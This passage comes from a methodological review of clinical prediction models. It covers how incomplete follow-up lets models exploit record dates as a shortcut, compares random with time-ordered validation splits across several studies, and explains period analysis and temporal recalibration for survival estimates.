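In each scenario, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with a yes-or-no output for each horizon, a Cox model, and a discrete-time survival model, which estimates the risk in each successive interval.

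| Scenario | Model | Five-year AUC | C-index | OCDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric censoring | Classifier | 0.740 | 0.505 | 0.876 |
| | Discrete-time | 0.733 | 0.506 | 0.671 |
| | Cox | 0.453 | 0.505 | 0.447 |
| Asymmetric censoring | Classifier | 0.821 | 0.610 | 0.923 |
| | Discrete-time | 0.806 | 0.606 | 0.856 |
| | Cox | 0.820 | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Real trend in risk | Classifier | 0.822 | 0.596 | 0.884 |
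| | Discrete-time | 0.814 | 0.587 | 0.739 |
| | Cox | 0.822 | 0.597 | 0.878 |

Under symmetric censoring, the date alone gave an AUC of 0.745, so the classifier's 0.740 was close to the most it could get from the date. The AUC rose with *r* and with the length of the horizon, as expected if the shortcut was the cause. The Cox model stayed near chance because it compares each person who has the event with people still under observation at the same time after their own index dates, and among those people the date made no difference to the risk.

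The discrete-time model's result is harder to explain. It too is supposed to count people only while they are under observation, so it should have found the same risk at every date. The way it divides time may be partly responsible. Someone whose follow-up ends partway through an interval counts in that interval if they have the event, but may not count if they remain well, which would make the risk just before the cutoff look too high. Whatever the cause, a neural network described as a survival model may still use the shortcut.

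Asymmetric censoring distorted the results of all the models. The Cox model's AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.82 because recent healthy people left observation too early and the comparison group at each point contained too few of them. The results were nearly identical to those with a real trend in risk, so a researcher who saw an AUC of 0.82, a C-index of 0.60 and an OCDC of 0.9 could not tell whether later patients were really at higher risk.

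### Weighting, longer follow-up and restriction

The next table shows what happened to the discrete-time model's five-year AUC when Xu and colleagues tried three remedies.

| Remedy | Symmetric censoring | Asymmetric censoring | Real trend in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| Weighting for censoring | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Extending follow-up to five years for all | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.581 |
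| Keeping only records at least five years old | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.532 |

Weighting had little effect because it can only increase the influence of five-year survivors in the data, and the recent records included none. *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* describes weights that depend on the patient's risk score and remain valid when censoring is related to that score. These weights could help when the score is only weakly related to the date. But if a high score identifies the recent records, there are no five-year survivors with high scores to weight.

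Extending follow-up removed the false accuracy in both censoring scenarios, but restricting the data to older records did so only under symmetric censoring. Under asymmetric censoring, the AUC remained at 0.63 because, even among records more than five years old, the later records of people who stayed well had shorter documented follow-up. A screening programme that follows the five-year rule therefore also has to check that healthy women from every period have had comparable chances to return.

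Xu and colleagues treat the scenario with a real trend as a control in which the date is a legitimate predictor. But extending follow-up cut the model's AUC in that scenario from 0.814 to 0.581, so most of its apparent accuracy still came from the cutoff. Real trends and missing follow-up can occur together, so evidence that risk has changed does not show that the change explains a model's high AUC.

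### The mammography experiment

Xu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 25,511 mammography exams from 8,702 women, performed between January 2013 and August 2020. They identified cancers from pathology records and used later screening visits to confirm that the other women were free of cancer. The original outcome data ended in August 2020, when the median documented follow-up was 4.5 years for the earlier exams and 1.3 years for the later ones. They later extended the outcome data to August 2025, which raised the median to 5.9 years for the whole dataset.

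They trained one neural network with the original outcomes and another with the extended outcomes. Both used the same images, network design, training settings and division of women into training and test sets. Neither network received the exam date, but a separate network could infer the year from the images with an AUC of 0.83.

| Horizon | Exams without enough follow-up (original) | Date-only AUC (original) | Model AUC (original) | Date-only AUC (extended) | Model AUC (extended) |
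|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the original outcomes, the exam date alone predicted cancers better than the network did at every horizon. The network also seemed to predict cancers better at longer horizons, which would be surprising, since an image presumably shows more about a cancer due in two years than about one due in five. This pattern disappeared with longer follow-up, and the network's AUC was 0.68 at all four horizons. A hospital might use the network to decide how often women should return for screening if its AUC were 0.86, but would have much less reason to do so at 0.68.

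The C-index fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.67. The OCDC, originally between 0.56 and 0.58, fell to 0.49. The original values were above 0.5 but far below the simulated ones, so the network's bias toward later exams looks small compared with a gap of 0.18 in AUC. The OCDC may understate this bias because it compares women with similar follow-up. Follow-up in this dataset depended so strongly on the exam date that healthy women with similar follow-up mostly had their exams at similar times.

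This is strong evidence that the original five-year AUC was too high, because the images were the same and only the outcomes changed. It does not show how much the shortcut reduced the network's ability to find women at risk, because the extension changed the outcomes used for both training and testing. Testing the original network against the extended outcomes would separate the two effects. The experiment also covers only one group of women and one network design, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

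### Evidence from other datasets

No other group appears to have repeated the mammography comparison, but Kvamme and Borgan, who met the same flaw in their music streaming data, had already simulated it in 2019. Their 10,000 simulated people all had the same risk, and the classifier again dropped people at the time of censoring. When the inputs revealed each person's censoring time, the predicted chance of survival followed the true curve up to that time and then fell to zero. For a person with true survival *S*(*t*) and censoring time *C*, the classifier approaches

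predicted survival at *t* = *S*(*t*) if *C* > *t*, and 0 otherwise

Two larger simulations varied how hard it was to infer the censoring time from the predictors. When the relationship was simple, the classifier received better weighted scores than a survival model, although its predictions were worse. The classifier could not exploit this flaw in the scoring when the relationship was complicated. Traces of a record's date should therefore do the most harm when they are obvious, such as a change of scanner, or when the training set is large enough for a network to learn subtle ones.

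Kvamme and Borgan thought classical statistical models were unlikely to have the problem, because these models seldom estimate event and censoring times precisely enough. The Cox model's result under symmetric censoring fits that view, but its AUC of 0.82 under asymmetric censoring does not. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since Kvamme and Borgan did not simulate healthy people whose follow-up was poorly documented. Such people are common in medical data, so the later result is safer to rely on there.

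A date can also become a shortcut for reasons unrelated to follow-up. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, trained five models to separate normal from abnormal thermal images of the breast. Their AUCs ranged from 0.940 to 0.990 on 52 test patients. The year of the image alone gave an AUC of 0.974, because the normal test images dated from 2012 to 2014 and the abnormal ones from 2013 to 2020. Longer follow-up would not help, since the problem came from when the dataset's creators collected each kind of case. A split by date would expose it, because every test image from 2015 onwards was abnormal and an AUC cannot be calculated without normal images.

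Researchers still use outcome rules that could allow the follow-up shortcut. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026), which predicts later diseases from hospital records, excludes patients with less than 3,650 days of follow-up unless they developed the disease being predicted. Follow-up ends at the last hospital discharge or at death. Recent patients therefore remain in the data only if they developed the disease, and patients without the disease remain only if they kept returning to hospital. If diagnostic codes or tests reveal a record's period, a model could learn to use that period to predict disease.

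### What a split by diagnosis date would reveal or hide

Xu and colleagues did not split the data by date in any of their experiments, so the effect of such a split can only be inferred. It depends mainly on how long the test patients have been followed and which outcomes the training data include.

A split by date should expose the shortcut if every test patient has been followed for the full horizon. Suppose that on the split date, the hospital with a constant hazard of 0.10 trains a five-year classifier, keeping patients diagnosed in the previous five years only if they have died. If the inputs reveal the diagnosis date, the classifier predicts almost certain death for patients diagnosed in those years, and probably for the test patients, who were diagnosed later. But after five years of follow-up, only 39% of the test patients have died. A random split of the original data would not reveal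 this error, because the recent survivors would be missing from its test set too.

If the test patients have incomplete follow-up, a split by date can increase the false accuracy. In the hospital example, a score that simply rises with the date has an AUC of 0.68 in a random test set. If the test set contains only patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards, the AUC rises to 0.74, because a larger share of them were diagnosed too recently to be known survivors. A real model might do worse than this score, since it would have to infer the order of dates later than any in its training data. It could do so if image quality had improved steadily, but its response to a new scanner would be hard to predict.

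Training on outcomes recorded after the split date can also hide the problem. If researchers train a model on patients diagnosed up to the end of 2017 but use their outcomes up to 2025, inferring the date improves its predictions much less during training, and the model may pass a valid test. When the model is then refitted for delivery on all patients, including those diagnosed in 2024, it can learn a shortcut that the tested version lacked. It is safer to exclude patients diagnosed too recently to have been followed for the full prediction horizon, whether or not they have had the event.

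Poor results on later patients can have other causes, and the date-only AUC helps to tell them apart. If this AUC is well above 0.5 when calculated from the training data as it was known on the split date, but close to 0.5 when the same patients have full follow-up, the cutoff was probably responsible. If it remains high with full and equally documented follow-up, the risk itself has probably changed.

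## Retrospective comparisons of random and time-ordered tests

Several research groups have tested models on the same records, once with a random split and once on later patients. Testing on later patients usually gives a lower AUC, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to nearly 0.1. Changes in patients or care explain only part of the difference, because the two tests often also differ in how many patients the model trained on and how the researchers selected them.

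### Early comparisons

Nestor and colleagues, who found the sudden fall in AUC after the 2008 change of record system, pointed out in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) that earlier studies using the same intensive care database had ignored dates when testing models. They trained models on 2001 and 2002 only, on the previous year, or on all previous years, and tested them on each year from 2003 to 2012. The models performed much better after the change of record system if they were trained on all previous years and used inputs grouped by clinical meaning instead of the raw fields.

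*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) isolated the effect of the training data's age. Its researchers trained eight models, each on 2,366 patients from a different year between 2008 and 2015, and tested them all on intensive care patients from 2016. Differences between the models therefore could not come from the test set or the amount of training data. The researchers interpreted a pattern in the year-to-year changes as drift, but seven changes are weak evidence.

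*AI Gone Astray* (2022) trained sepsis models on some of the patients from 2008–2010, then tested the same models on the remaining patients from those years and on all patients from three later periods. The first test shows how well a model works for new patients from its own period, so any further drop in performance on the later patients must come from differences between the periods.

### Repeated tests on six data sources

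Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison, simulating deployment at successive dates in six data sources. They tested each model on held-out patients from the latest period in its training data and on patients from every later period. They compared logistic regression with boosted decision trees and a simple neural network, and used a larger neural network for X-rays. They also trained a model on a random sample from all years and calculated its AUC separately for each year.

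| Data | Outcome | Period | AUC with a random split | AUC over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer registry, breast | Five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 0.888 | Rises sharply near 1988; several models drop around 2003 |
| US cancer registry, colon | Five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 0.863 | As above |
| US cancer registry, lung | Five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 0.894 | As above |
| US covid-19 hospital patients | Death | 2020–2022 | 0.837 | Varies smoothly |
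| Pennsylvania covid-19 patients | Death within 90 days | 2020–2022 | 0.928 | Erratic at first, then steadier |
| Boston intensive care | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | 0.935 | Fairly stable |
| US liver transplant waiting list | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | 0.846 | Fairly stable |
| Boston chest X-rays | 14 findings | 2010–2018 | 0.860 | Fairly stable |

The random-split AUCs are for logistic regression, except for the X-rays. In most years, the random-split model did better than any model a hospital could have built by then. It had the advantage of training on other patients from the test year and later years. It also had more training data than most of the simulated models, so the gap does not measure only change over time.

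Performance on the two Boston datasets may be less stable than it appears. Zhou and colleagues note that the three-year date ranges could smooth out changes.

The clearest failures occurred in data from the SEER cancer registry, which changed how it recorded tumour extent. One set of fields covered 1983 to 1987, and a more detailed set covered 1988 to 2003. The AUC of newly trained models rose sharply when SEER introduced each set. When SEER discontinued the second set after 2003, models that relied on it lost much of their accuracy, though the disease had not changed.

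In the lung cancer data, models trained only on the latest four years failed when the detailed fields disappeared. By 1991, their training data included no patients from before those fields existed. Models trained on all years since 1975 avoided the drop in performance, probably because they had learned to make predictions without the fields.

A random split hides this problem, and a single split by date could easily miss it too. A model trained on data up to 1995 and tested on patients from 1996 to 2002 would have had the same fields throughout. The failure shows up only if the test period extends past the change, which is more likely when a model is tested on every later year.

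### Simple and complex models

In the random split, the neural network slightly outperformed logistic regression on all three cancers, by 0.003 to 0.006. On later patients, logistic regression overtook it after 30 years for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. In the national covid-19 data, both complex models started ahead and fell behind after about seven months.

This did not happen in every dataset. Boosted trees stayed ahead of logistic regression throughout for breast cancer and the liver waiting list, while logistic regression was best from the start in intensive care. The 30-year result is also weak because the data end in 2013, so only models dated 1983 or earlier could be tested 30 years later. Still, a lead of 0.006 in a random split is a poor reason to choose a model that a hospital will use for ten years.

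Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Jung and Shah predicted wound healing. Combining several models improved accuracy when the researchers split the data by patient, but the benefit disappeared when they split by date.

### Whether the survival outcomes were known in time

Zhou and colleagues took all cancer outcomes from the November 2020 release of the registry, which contains records up to 2018, and excluded patients diagnosed after 2013 to allow five years of follow-up. They did not remove outcomes recorded after each simulated deployment date, so they trained the models on some outcomes that would not have been known at that date.

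The published patient counts also suggest a problem with the outcome. Zhou and colleagues define it as being alive five years after diagnosis, but for each cancer, the number of "survivors" exactly equals the number of patients listed as alive or dead of another cause: 378,758 for breast cancer, 135,065 for colon cancer and 49,997 for lung cancer. These numbers should differ, because some patients die of their cancer after more than five years and others die of something else sooner. The models apparently predicted whether a patient had died of the cancer by the end of the records, which was more than 40 years after diagnosis for patients diagnosed in 1975 but only about five years for those diagnosed in 2013.

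If so, the follow-up shortcut may have inflated the random-split AUCs in the table, because the coding fields reveal roughly when each patient was diagnosed. The year-by-year results are less prone to this problem, since patients diagnosed in the same year had similar follow-up, but some of their decline over time could still come from the changing meaning of the outcome. The drop around 2003 is harder to explain this way, because follow-up shortened by only one year at a time and the drop coincided with the loss of important fields.

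The delays in the other datasets are shorter but still matter when the simulated dates are close together. For the Pennsylvania patients, Zhou and colleagues simulated a new deployment every month and predicted death within 90 days. Three months of a four-month training window would include patients whose 90 days were not yet over.

### Selecting patients by their outcome

Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, tested whether a split by date makes up for a poor choice of patients. They predicted death or entry into hospice care within a year of admission to a New York hospital. They built and tested the models on admissions from 2013 to 2016, and held out those from 2017 to simulate deployment.

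Major and colleagues selected the admissions in two ways. The first worked backwards from the outcome and took one admission per patient, the one closest to 12 months before death or, for survivors, before the last contact with the hospital. This produces tidy data but can't be done for a patient who has just arrived, because the outcome isn't known yet. The second worked forwards from admission and included patients as they came in, with repeat visits. For each method, they trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and tested it on a random sample and on new patients from 2016.

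| Selection | AUC, random test | AUC, 2016 patients | AUC, 2017 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards from the outcome | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Forwards from admission | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.883 |

With backward selection, the random test overstated the 2017 AUC by 0.063, and the later test overstated it by only 0.022. The model still had an AUC 0.051 lower than the one built with forward selection, for which the two tests gave nearly the same result.

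Splitting by date could not correct for the selection because Major and colleagues chose the 2016 test patients by the same rule as the training patients. Both groups lacked most of the repeat admissions the hospital would see in practice. This mattered most for setting an alarm threshold. When Major and colleagues chose a threshold on either retrospective test set and applied it to the 2017 data, the share of alarms that were correct and the share of deaths the model caught both changed greatly.

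Backward selection also made the period of admission predictive of survival. Patients who survive tend to keep returning, so their last contact is often recent. The method selected about 4,800 survivors a year from 2013 to 2015 but 7,861 from 2016, while the number of deaths barely rose.

The experiment does not show that selection alone caused the 0.051 difference, because the forward model was trained on 57,747 admissions and the backward model on 12,272. Major and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger sample. Training the forward model on a random sample of 12,272 admissions would have separated the effect of selection from that of sample size.

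The 2017 test was also less realistic than its "real-world" label suggests. Of 29,382 admissions, Major and colleagues kept the 17,868 in which the patient was known to have died or had at least a year of follow-up. They mistakenly dropped patients with incomplete follow-up but kept those who had died, which gave a death rate of 13.7%. If the patients in the 11,514 excluded admissions had all survived, the rate would have been 8.3%, close to the 8.5% for the whole study.

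Major and colleagues call the forward design, which uses a later test set, "conservative", partly because another measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.469 in the 2016 test to 0.565 in 2017. But that measure depends on how common the event is, and a useless model scores about the event rate. The event rate was 7.0% in the 2016 test set and nearly twice that in 2017, which weakens the conclusion because the rise may not mean that the model worked better than expected. On AUC, which does not depend on the event rate in this way, the later test was slightly optimistic.

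### Comparisons since 2025

Schuessler, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally*, proposed checks for a hospital to run on its own dated records. The checks cover changes in patients and outcomes, how long a model lasts, and whether having more data helps more than having recent data. Schuessler and colleagues applied them to models predicting which cancer patients would need acute care, using records of over 24,000 patients treated from 2010 to 2022. Predictors and outcomes both fluctuated over the years, but the researchers describe the overall signs of drift as only moderate.

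Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) found a larger difference in children's intensive care. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, they predicted each day whether doctors would switch a child from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.847 in a random split and 0.780 on the latest 20% of patients. For an LSTM, a neural network that reads the days in sequence, the AUC fell from 0.838 to 0.743. Logistic regression's lead grew from 0.009 to 0.037, which is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues.

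The outcome in this study was a doctor's decision, so a change in prescribing habits could lower the AUC even if the children were similar. A later test also cannot show whether the switches were good decisions, because if doctors switched too late in both periods, an accurate model would predict those late switches.

Some comparisons found almost no difference. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* reported an AUC of 0.826 in a random split and 0.819 on 172 later patients. Only about 36 of the later patients (20.9%) had an event, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The reported interval for the calibration slope, 0.79 to 1.09, is surprisingly narrow for so few events. The covid-19 model in Riley and colleagues' example needed 408 events for an interval of that width.

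Small test sets can also make a model appear to improve. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* describes a model that predicts liver damage after heart bypass surgery. Its AUC was 0.884 on the 439 earlier patients used for training and 0.955 on 187 later ones. Chance is the most likely explanation for the increase, because only 18 of the later patients had liver damage and a model rarely works better on new patients than on those it was fitted to.

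Random and time-ordered tests may lead to the same choice between models even when they give different accuracy. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* compared its best model with a rule that repeats the previous day's answer. The later patients were very different, but the model's small gain over the rule on one measure and small loss against it on another were about the same as in the random split. This is probably because the proportion of answers that changed from one day to the next stayed between 3.8% and 4.0% in all periods.

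### Regression and machine learning for thyroid cancer

Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026), in *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, studied 861 patients who had thyroid surgery at a Spanish hospital. They trained five models on 432 patients from before 2019 and tested them on 429 patients from 2019 onwards, 92 of whom had cancer. All the models used the same 12 predictors, including age, hormone levels and ultrasound features.

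| Model | AUC on later patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.838 | 0.789–0.884 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | 0.795–0.886 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.802–0.886 |
| Bagged trees | 0.821 | 0.774–0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.707–0.827 |

The differences between logistic regression and the three tree-based models could easily be due to chance. The neural network did significantly worse, but it had very little data. Its average AUC rose from 0.663 with a quarter of the training patients to 0.785 with all of them and was still rising, while the random forest and XGBoost had nearly stopped improving. The result supports using regression with a few hundred patients and a short list of predictors, but it is little evidence about larger datasets or models that use the ultrasound images directly.

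The later test also showed that the regression model underestimated the risk of cancer, a calibration problem that the AUC does not measure. The calibration intercept was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.67), so the odds of cancer were about 1.5 times as high as predicted. Fernández Alba and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's calibration as good, and its slope of 1.12 is close to 1. The proportion of patients with cancer hardly changed, from 21.8% before 2019 to 21.4% after, but doctors recorded fewer warning signs in the later patients, which lowered the predicted risks. For example, the share with microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) fell from 19.0% to 10.5%.

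The researchers attribute these changes to the gradual adoption of new ultrasound criteria. If that is right, the same nodule would have received a lower predicted risk in 2022 than in 2012 because doctors described it differently. A random split would probably have shown little or none of this error.

### Patients missing from both periods

Testing a model on later patients cannot reveal a problem that affects earlier and later patients equally. The thyroid study included only patients who had surgery, because only surgery gives a definite diagnosis. Most people with thyroid nodules never have an operation, and those who do are more likely to have cancer. Fernández Alba and colleagues acknowledge that their predicted risks may not hold for patients whom doctors only monitor.

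At the alarm threshold, a predicted risk of 9.55%, the model detected 79 of the 92 cancers in the test set. The threshold came from an earlier validation of the original model, which included patients from the later test period. The 2019 split kept the test patients out of model training, but some of them may have influenced the threshold.

### A perfect score on later patients

In *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Shu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 400 patients with chronic kidney disease at a hospital in Wuhan would start dialysis. They trained a random forest on 280 patients and tested it on 120 later ones. The AUC was 1.000.

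There is no clear evidence for one possible explanation, that the predictors contain the outcome. The most influential predictors were creatinine, urine protein and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors use the same signs of kidney failure to decide when to start dialysis, so predicting dialysis is easier than most prediction tasks. In cross-validation, eGFR and urine protein alone gave an AUC of 0.966. But none of the listed predictors records dialysis itself, and using kidney function to predict dialysis is legitimate if the tests came first. Shu and colleagues report a median of 12 months between the baseline tests and dialysis, though they do not explain how they chose the baseline visit.

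Close predictors would not explain a perfect score anyway, because the outcomes were incomplete. Follow-up ended on 31 December 2024, and the test patients had supposedly all been admitted that year. Someone admitted with failing kidneys in November 2024 who started dialysis in March 2025 would count as not having needed it. A good model of 12-month risk should rate some such patients as high risk, which would lower its measured AUC.

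It is also unclear whether the test patients came later than the training patients. Shu and colleagues split the file at 70%, "assuming the data are chronologically ordered by admission date". The published accuracy figures imply that 32 or 33 of the 120 test patients, about 27%, had started dialysis. If the test patients had arrived evenly through 2024, half of them would have had less than six months of follow-up. Across the whole study, only a quarter of the patients who started dialysis did so within eight months, so 27% would be surprisingly high for a group followed so briefly.

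A more serious possibility is that each patient appears in the file twice, which would make every patient count even. All but one of the published counts are even, including the numbers of men, smokers and people with diabetes in both the dialysis and non-dialysis groups. The exception, 167 patients without high uric acid, appears to be a misprint because it leaves the group's total one short. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, 20 independent counts would all be even about once in a million times.

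The model's errors fit this explanation. It made one false alarm in the test set, and the subgroup results, which cover all 400 records, imply two in total. Both were for men under 65 with diabetes and stage 4 disease, and could be the same man recorded twice. If the second half of the file was a copy of the first, each of the 120 test records would have had a copy among the 280 training records, and a random forest could have classified nearly all of them correctly by matching them to those copies. Only the original patient identifiers could confirm this. Until somebody checks them, the perfect AUC is not good evidence that the model works for later patients.

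Leaving a gap between the training and test periods does not reliably remove the effect of overlap. Hendel tried such a gap with data on mortgages and computer hard drives. For mortgages, a model's AUC was still 0.032 higher when its training set included earlier records of the test loans. For hard drives, the remaining difference of 0.019 could have been due to chance.

### A claim of readiness based on 41 patients

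*A Knowledge-Enhanced Multimodal Framework with Genomic Reconstruction for DLBCL Drug Response Prediction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether patients with an aggressive lymphoma will respond completely to standard treatment. The model combines scan reports, laboratory results and gene sequencing, and estimates missing genetic data. It had an average AUC of 0.803 in cross-validation and 0.897 on later patients. Xu, Li and colleagues conclude that the test on later patients shows the "suitability of our model for real-world clinical deployment".

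The paper gives the results of the later test only as percentages. An accuracy of 82.93% is 34 out of 41, and a recall of 96.43% is 27 out of 28, so the test set had 41 patients, of whom 28 responded completely and 13 did not. The table shows the results for the new model and its closest competitor, MCMoE.

| | New model | MCMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete responders identified | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
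| Other patients identified | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Correct predictions | 34 of 41 | 34 of 41 |

The two models made the same number of correct predictions. MCMoE would have been more useful to doctors looking for patients who might need a different treatment, because it found 11 of the 13, while the new model found seven. The new model had the higher AUC (0.897 against 0.857), but there were so few patients that a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 for its AUC.

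Two of the other models in the comparison, DeepTTC and BANDRP, each predicted a complete response for 40 of the 41 patients and identified none of the 13 who did not have one. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 79%, compared with 81% for predicting a complete response for every patient.

Xu, Li and colleagues may also have used data from the later patients to develop the model. They used the same 125 patients for cross-validation and the later test, and chose one of the model's main settings using a single split that apparently included all of them. They started with 798 patients and excluded 673, many of whom lacked scans, complete follow-up or other essential information. A hospital using the model would see patients like these in every period, but the later test did not include them.

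The researchers recommend testing the model on larger groups of patients from several hospitals. That conclusion is more reasonable than the claim about deployment.

### How often researchers split by time

Zhou and colleagues found that time-ordered tests were rare in papers from two years of a conference on machine learning in health and in articles from the journal *Radiology* that mentioned machine learning. Of the 57 papers that trained or tested a model, only one clearly split its data by time. Three did not describe their split well enough to tell, and the other 53 did not split by time. One possible reason is that many public medical datasets lack true dates.

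Major and colleagues found a similar preference for random test sets in an earlier, smaller review. Four of the 13 studies they examined also simplified the data by selecting convenient patients or adding copies of rare events.

A newer and much larger survey, *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,063 studies published from 2015 to 2026.

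| How researchers tested the model | Studies |
|---|---|
| On the training patients only | 161 (15%) |
| Cross-validation, bootstrapping or similar | 420 (40%) |
| Random split | 123 (12%) |
| Split by time or place, or method not stated | 20 (2%) |
| Separate data | 336 (32%) |

At most 2% of the studies divided a single dataset by date. The share that tested on later patients could be higher, because "separate data" can include patients who came to the same hospital later. However, only 51 studies combined prospective or trial data with external or temporal validation.

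Ghimire and colleagues also found that the average reported AUC was 0.86, both across all studies and among the 241 with external or temporal validation. The two averages cover different models, diseases and outcomes, so their match doesn't show that models work equally well on later patients. Studies that put the same model through both random and time-ordered tests are better evidence.

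## Studies of changing risk and model updating

Models tested on later patients often still rank them well but predict the wrong average risk, as EuroSCORE did in Britain and Ireland. When this error develops gradually, researchers call it calibration drift. Long-range predictions are especially prone to it because observing ten-year survival directly requires patients diagnosed at least ten years ago, and if treatment has improved since, those patients did worse than today's patients will.

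### Period analysis

Cancer registries partly address this problem with period analysis, which Brenner and Gefeller introduced in 1996. Researchers choose a recent window of calendar time, such as 2024 and 2025, and count only the deaths and follow-up time within it, which excludes anyone who died earlier. A patient diagnosed in March 2015 and still alive in January 2024 enters the calculation almost nine years after diagnosis, and so helps to estimate the risk of dying in the tenth year but not in the first. Patients diagnosed in 2024 contribute to the estimates for the first two years. Researchers then multiply the survival proportions for each of the first ten years after diagnosis to get ten-year survival.

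Suppose a hospital diagnoses the same number of patients every 1 January from 2016 to 2025. Without a new treatment, 10% of surviving patients die each year. In one version, a new drug halves this yearly risk from 2021 for everyone with the disease. In the other, a better operation at diagnosis halves it only for patients diagnosed from 2021 onwards.

| Data used to estimate ten-year survival | New drug | New operation |
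|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed in 2016 only | 46% | 35% |
| All patients, all years | 55% | 39% |
| Time in 2024 and 2025 only (period analysis) | 60% | 45% |
| True figure for patients diagnosed in 2026 | 60% | 60% |

Period analysis estimates survival correctly for the new drug because everyone in the window benefits from it. For the new operation, it recovers only part of the improvement because the later years of the survival curve still come from patients who had the old operation. In both cases, it assumes that care will stay as it was in the window.

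*Up-to-date estimates of long-term cancer survival in England and Wales* used cancer registry data to compare period estimates with traditional ones for 26 cancers, and found that the period estimates of ten-year survival were higher for 22 of them. *Long-term cancer patient survival achieved by the end of the 20th century* found that period estimates of 20-year survival in Finland were much higher than traditional ones for all the common cancers except those of the pancreas and lung, for which survival had barely improved. The choice of method therefore matters, but researchers can't tell which estimate is more accurate until they see how long later patients survive.

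### Temporal recalibration

A short window contains few deaths, which is a bigger problem for a prediction model than for a single survival curve, because the model also has to estimate a weight for every predictor. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, proposed a compromise with two steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data and keep its predictor weights.
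2. Hold those weights fixed and re-estimate the baseline risk from the recent window, with the same delayed entry as in period analysis.

For a proportional hazards model, such as Cox regression, the updated hazard at time *t* after diagnosis is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀,new(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + …)

where the *β*s come from all the data and *h*₀,new comes from the window.

Suppose a model has one predictor, whether the cancer has spread, and hazards stay constant after diagnosis. In the full data, the baseline hazard is 0.07 per year, and spread doubles it. In the recent window, there are 200 deaths over 2,000 years of observation in patients without spread and 1,000 in patients with spread. If spread still doubles the hazard, each year with spread counts twice, so the new baseline is 200/(2,000 + 2 × 1,000), or 0.05 per year. The predicted ten-year risk falls from 50% to 39% for a patient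 without spread and from 75% to 63% for a patient with spread. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the C-index can't change.

### The colon cancer studies

Booth and colleagues tried both methods on colon cancer patients in the American SEER registry. They trained the models on data from 1996 to 2005, with 2004 and 2005 as the recent window, and tested them on 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006 and followed until 2015. The full training data included 48,861 patients and 12,040 deaths from colon cancer, but only 2,900 of those deaths occurred in the recent window.

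The ordinary model predicted a ten-year risk 17% higher than observed. Temporal recalibration reduced the excess to 9%, and period analysis reduced it to 10%. In absolute terms, the error in predicted survival fell from 5.6 percentage points to about 3. The C-index was 0.788 for all three models. Nearly half of the error disappeared without any new data. The rest probably remained in part because only patients diagnosed in 1996 had reached their tenth year by the end of 2005. Care may also have continued to improve after that.

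In a second experiment, Booth and colleagues compared ways of updating, for the patients of 2006, a model built on data from 1986 to 1995. These models left out tumour stage, which the registry did not provide before 1995.

| Data for predictor weights | Data for baseline | Error in ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1995 | 1986–1995 | 12 points |
| 1986–2005 | 1986–2005 | 8 points |
| 1996–2005 | 1996–2005 | 5 points |
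| 1986–1995 | 2004–2005 | Under 2 points |
| 1996–2005 | 2004–2005 | Under 2 points |
| 2004–2005 | 2004–2005 | Under 2 points |

Once the baseline was estimated from 2004 and 2005 data, the age of the weights hardly mattered. At least for average survival, almost all of the old model's error came from its baseline.

Both experiments treated death from another cause as censoring. This exaggerates the risk of dying from cancer, because a patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. In Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023), *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, the researchers therefore fitted one model for cancer deaths and another for other deaths, recalibrated each, and combined them:

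risk of cancer death by time *t* = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) × *h*cancer(*u*) d*u*

Here *S*(*u*) is the probability of being alive at time *u*, which depends on both hazards. If each hazard is 0.05 per year, the ten-year risk of dying from cancer is 32%. A calculation that leaves out deaths from other causes gives 39%.

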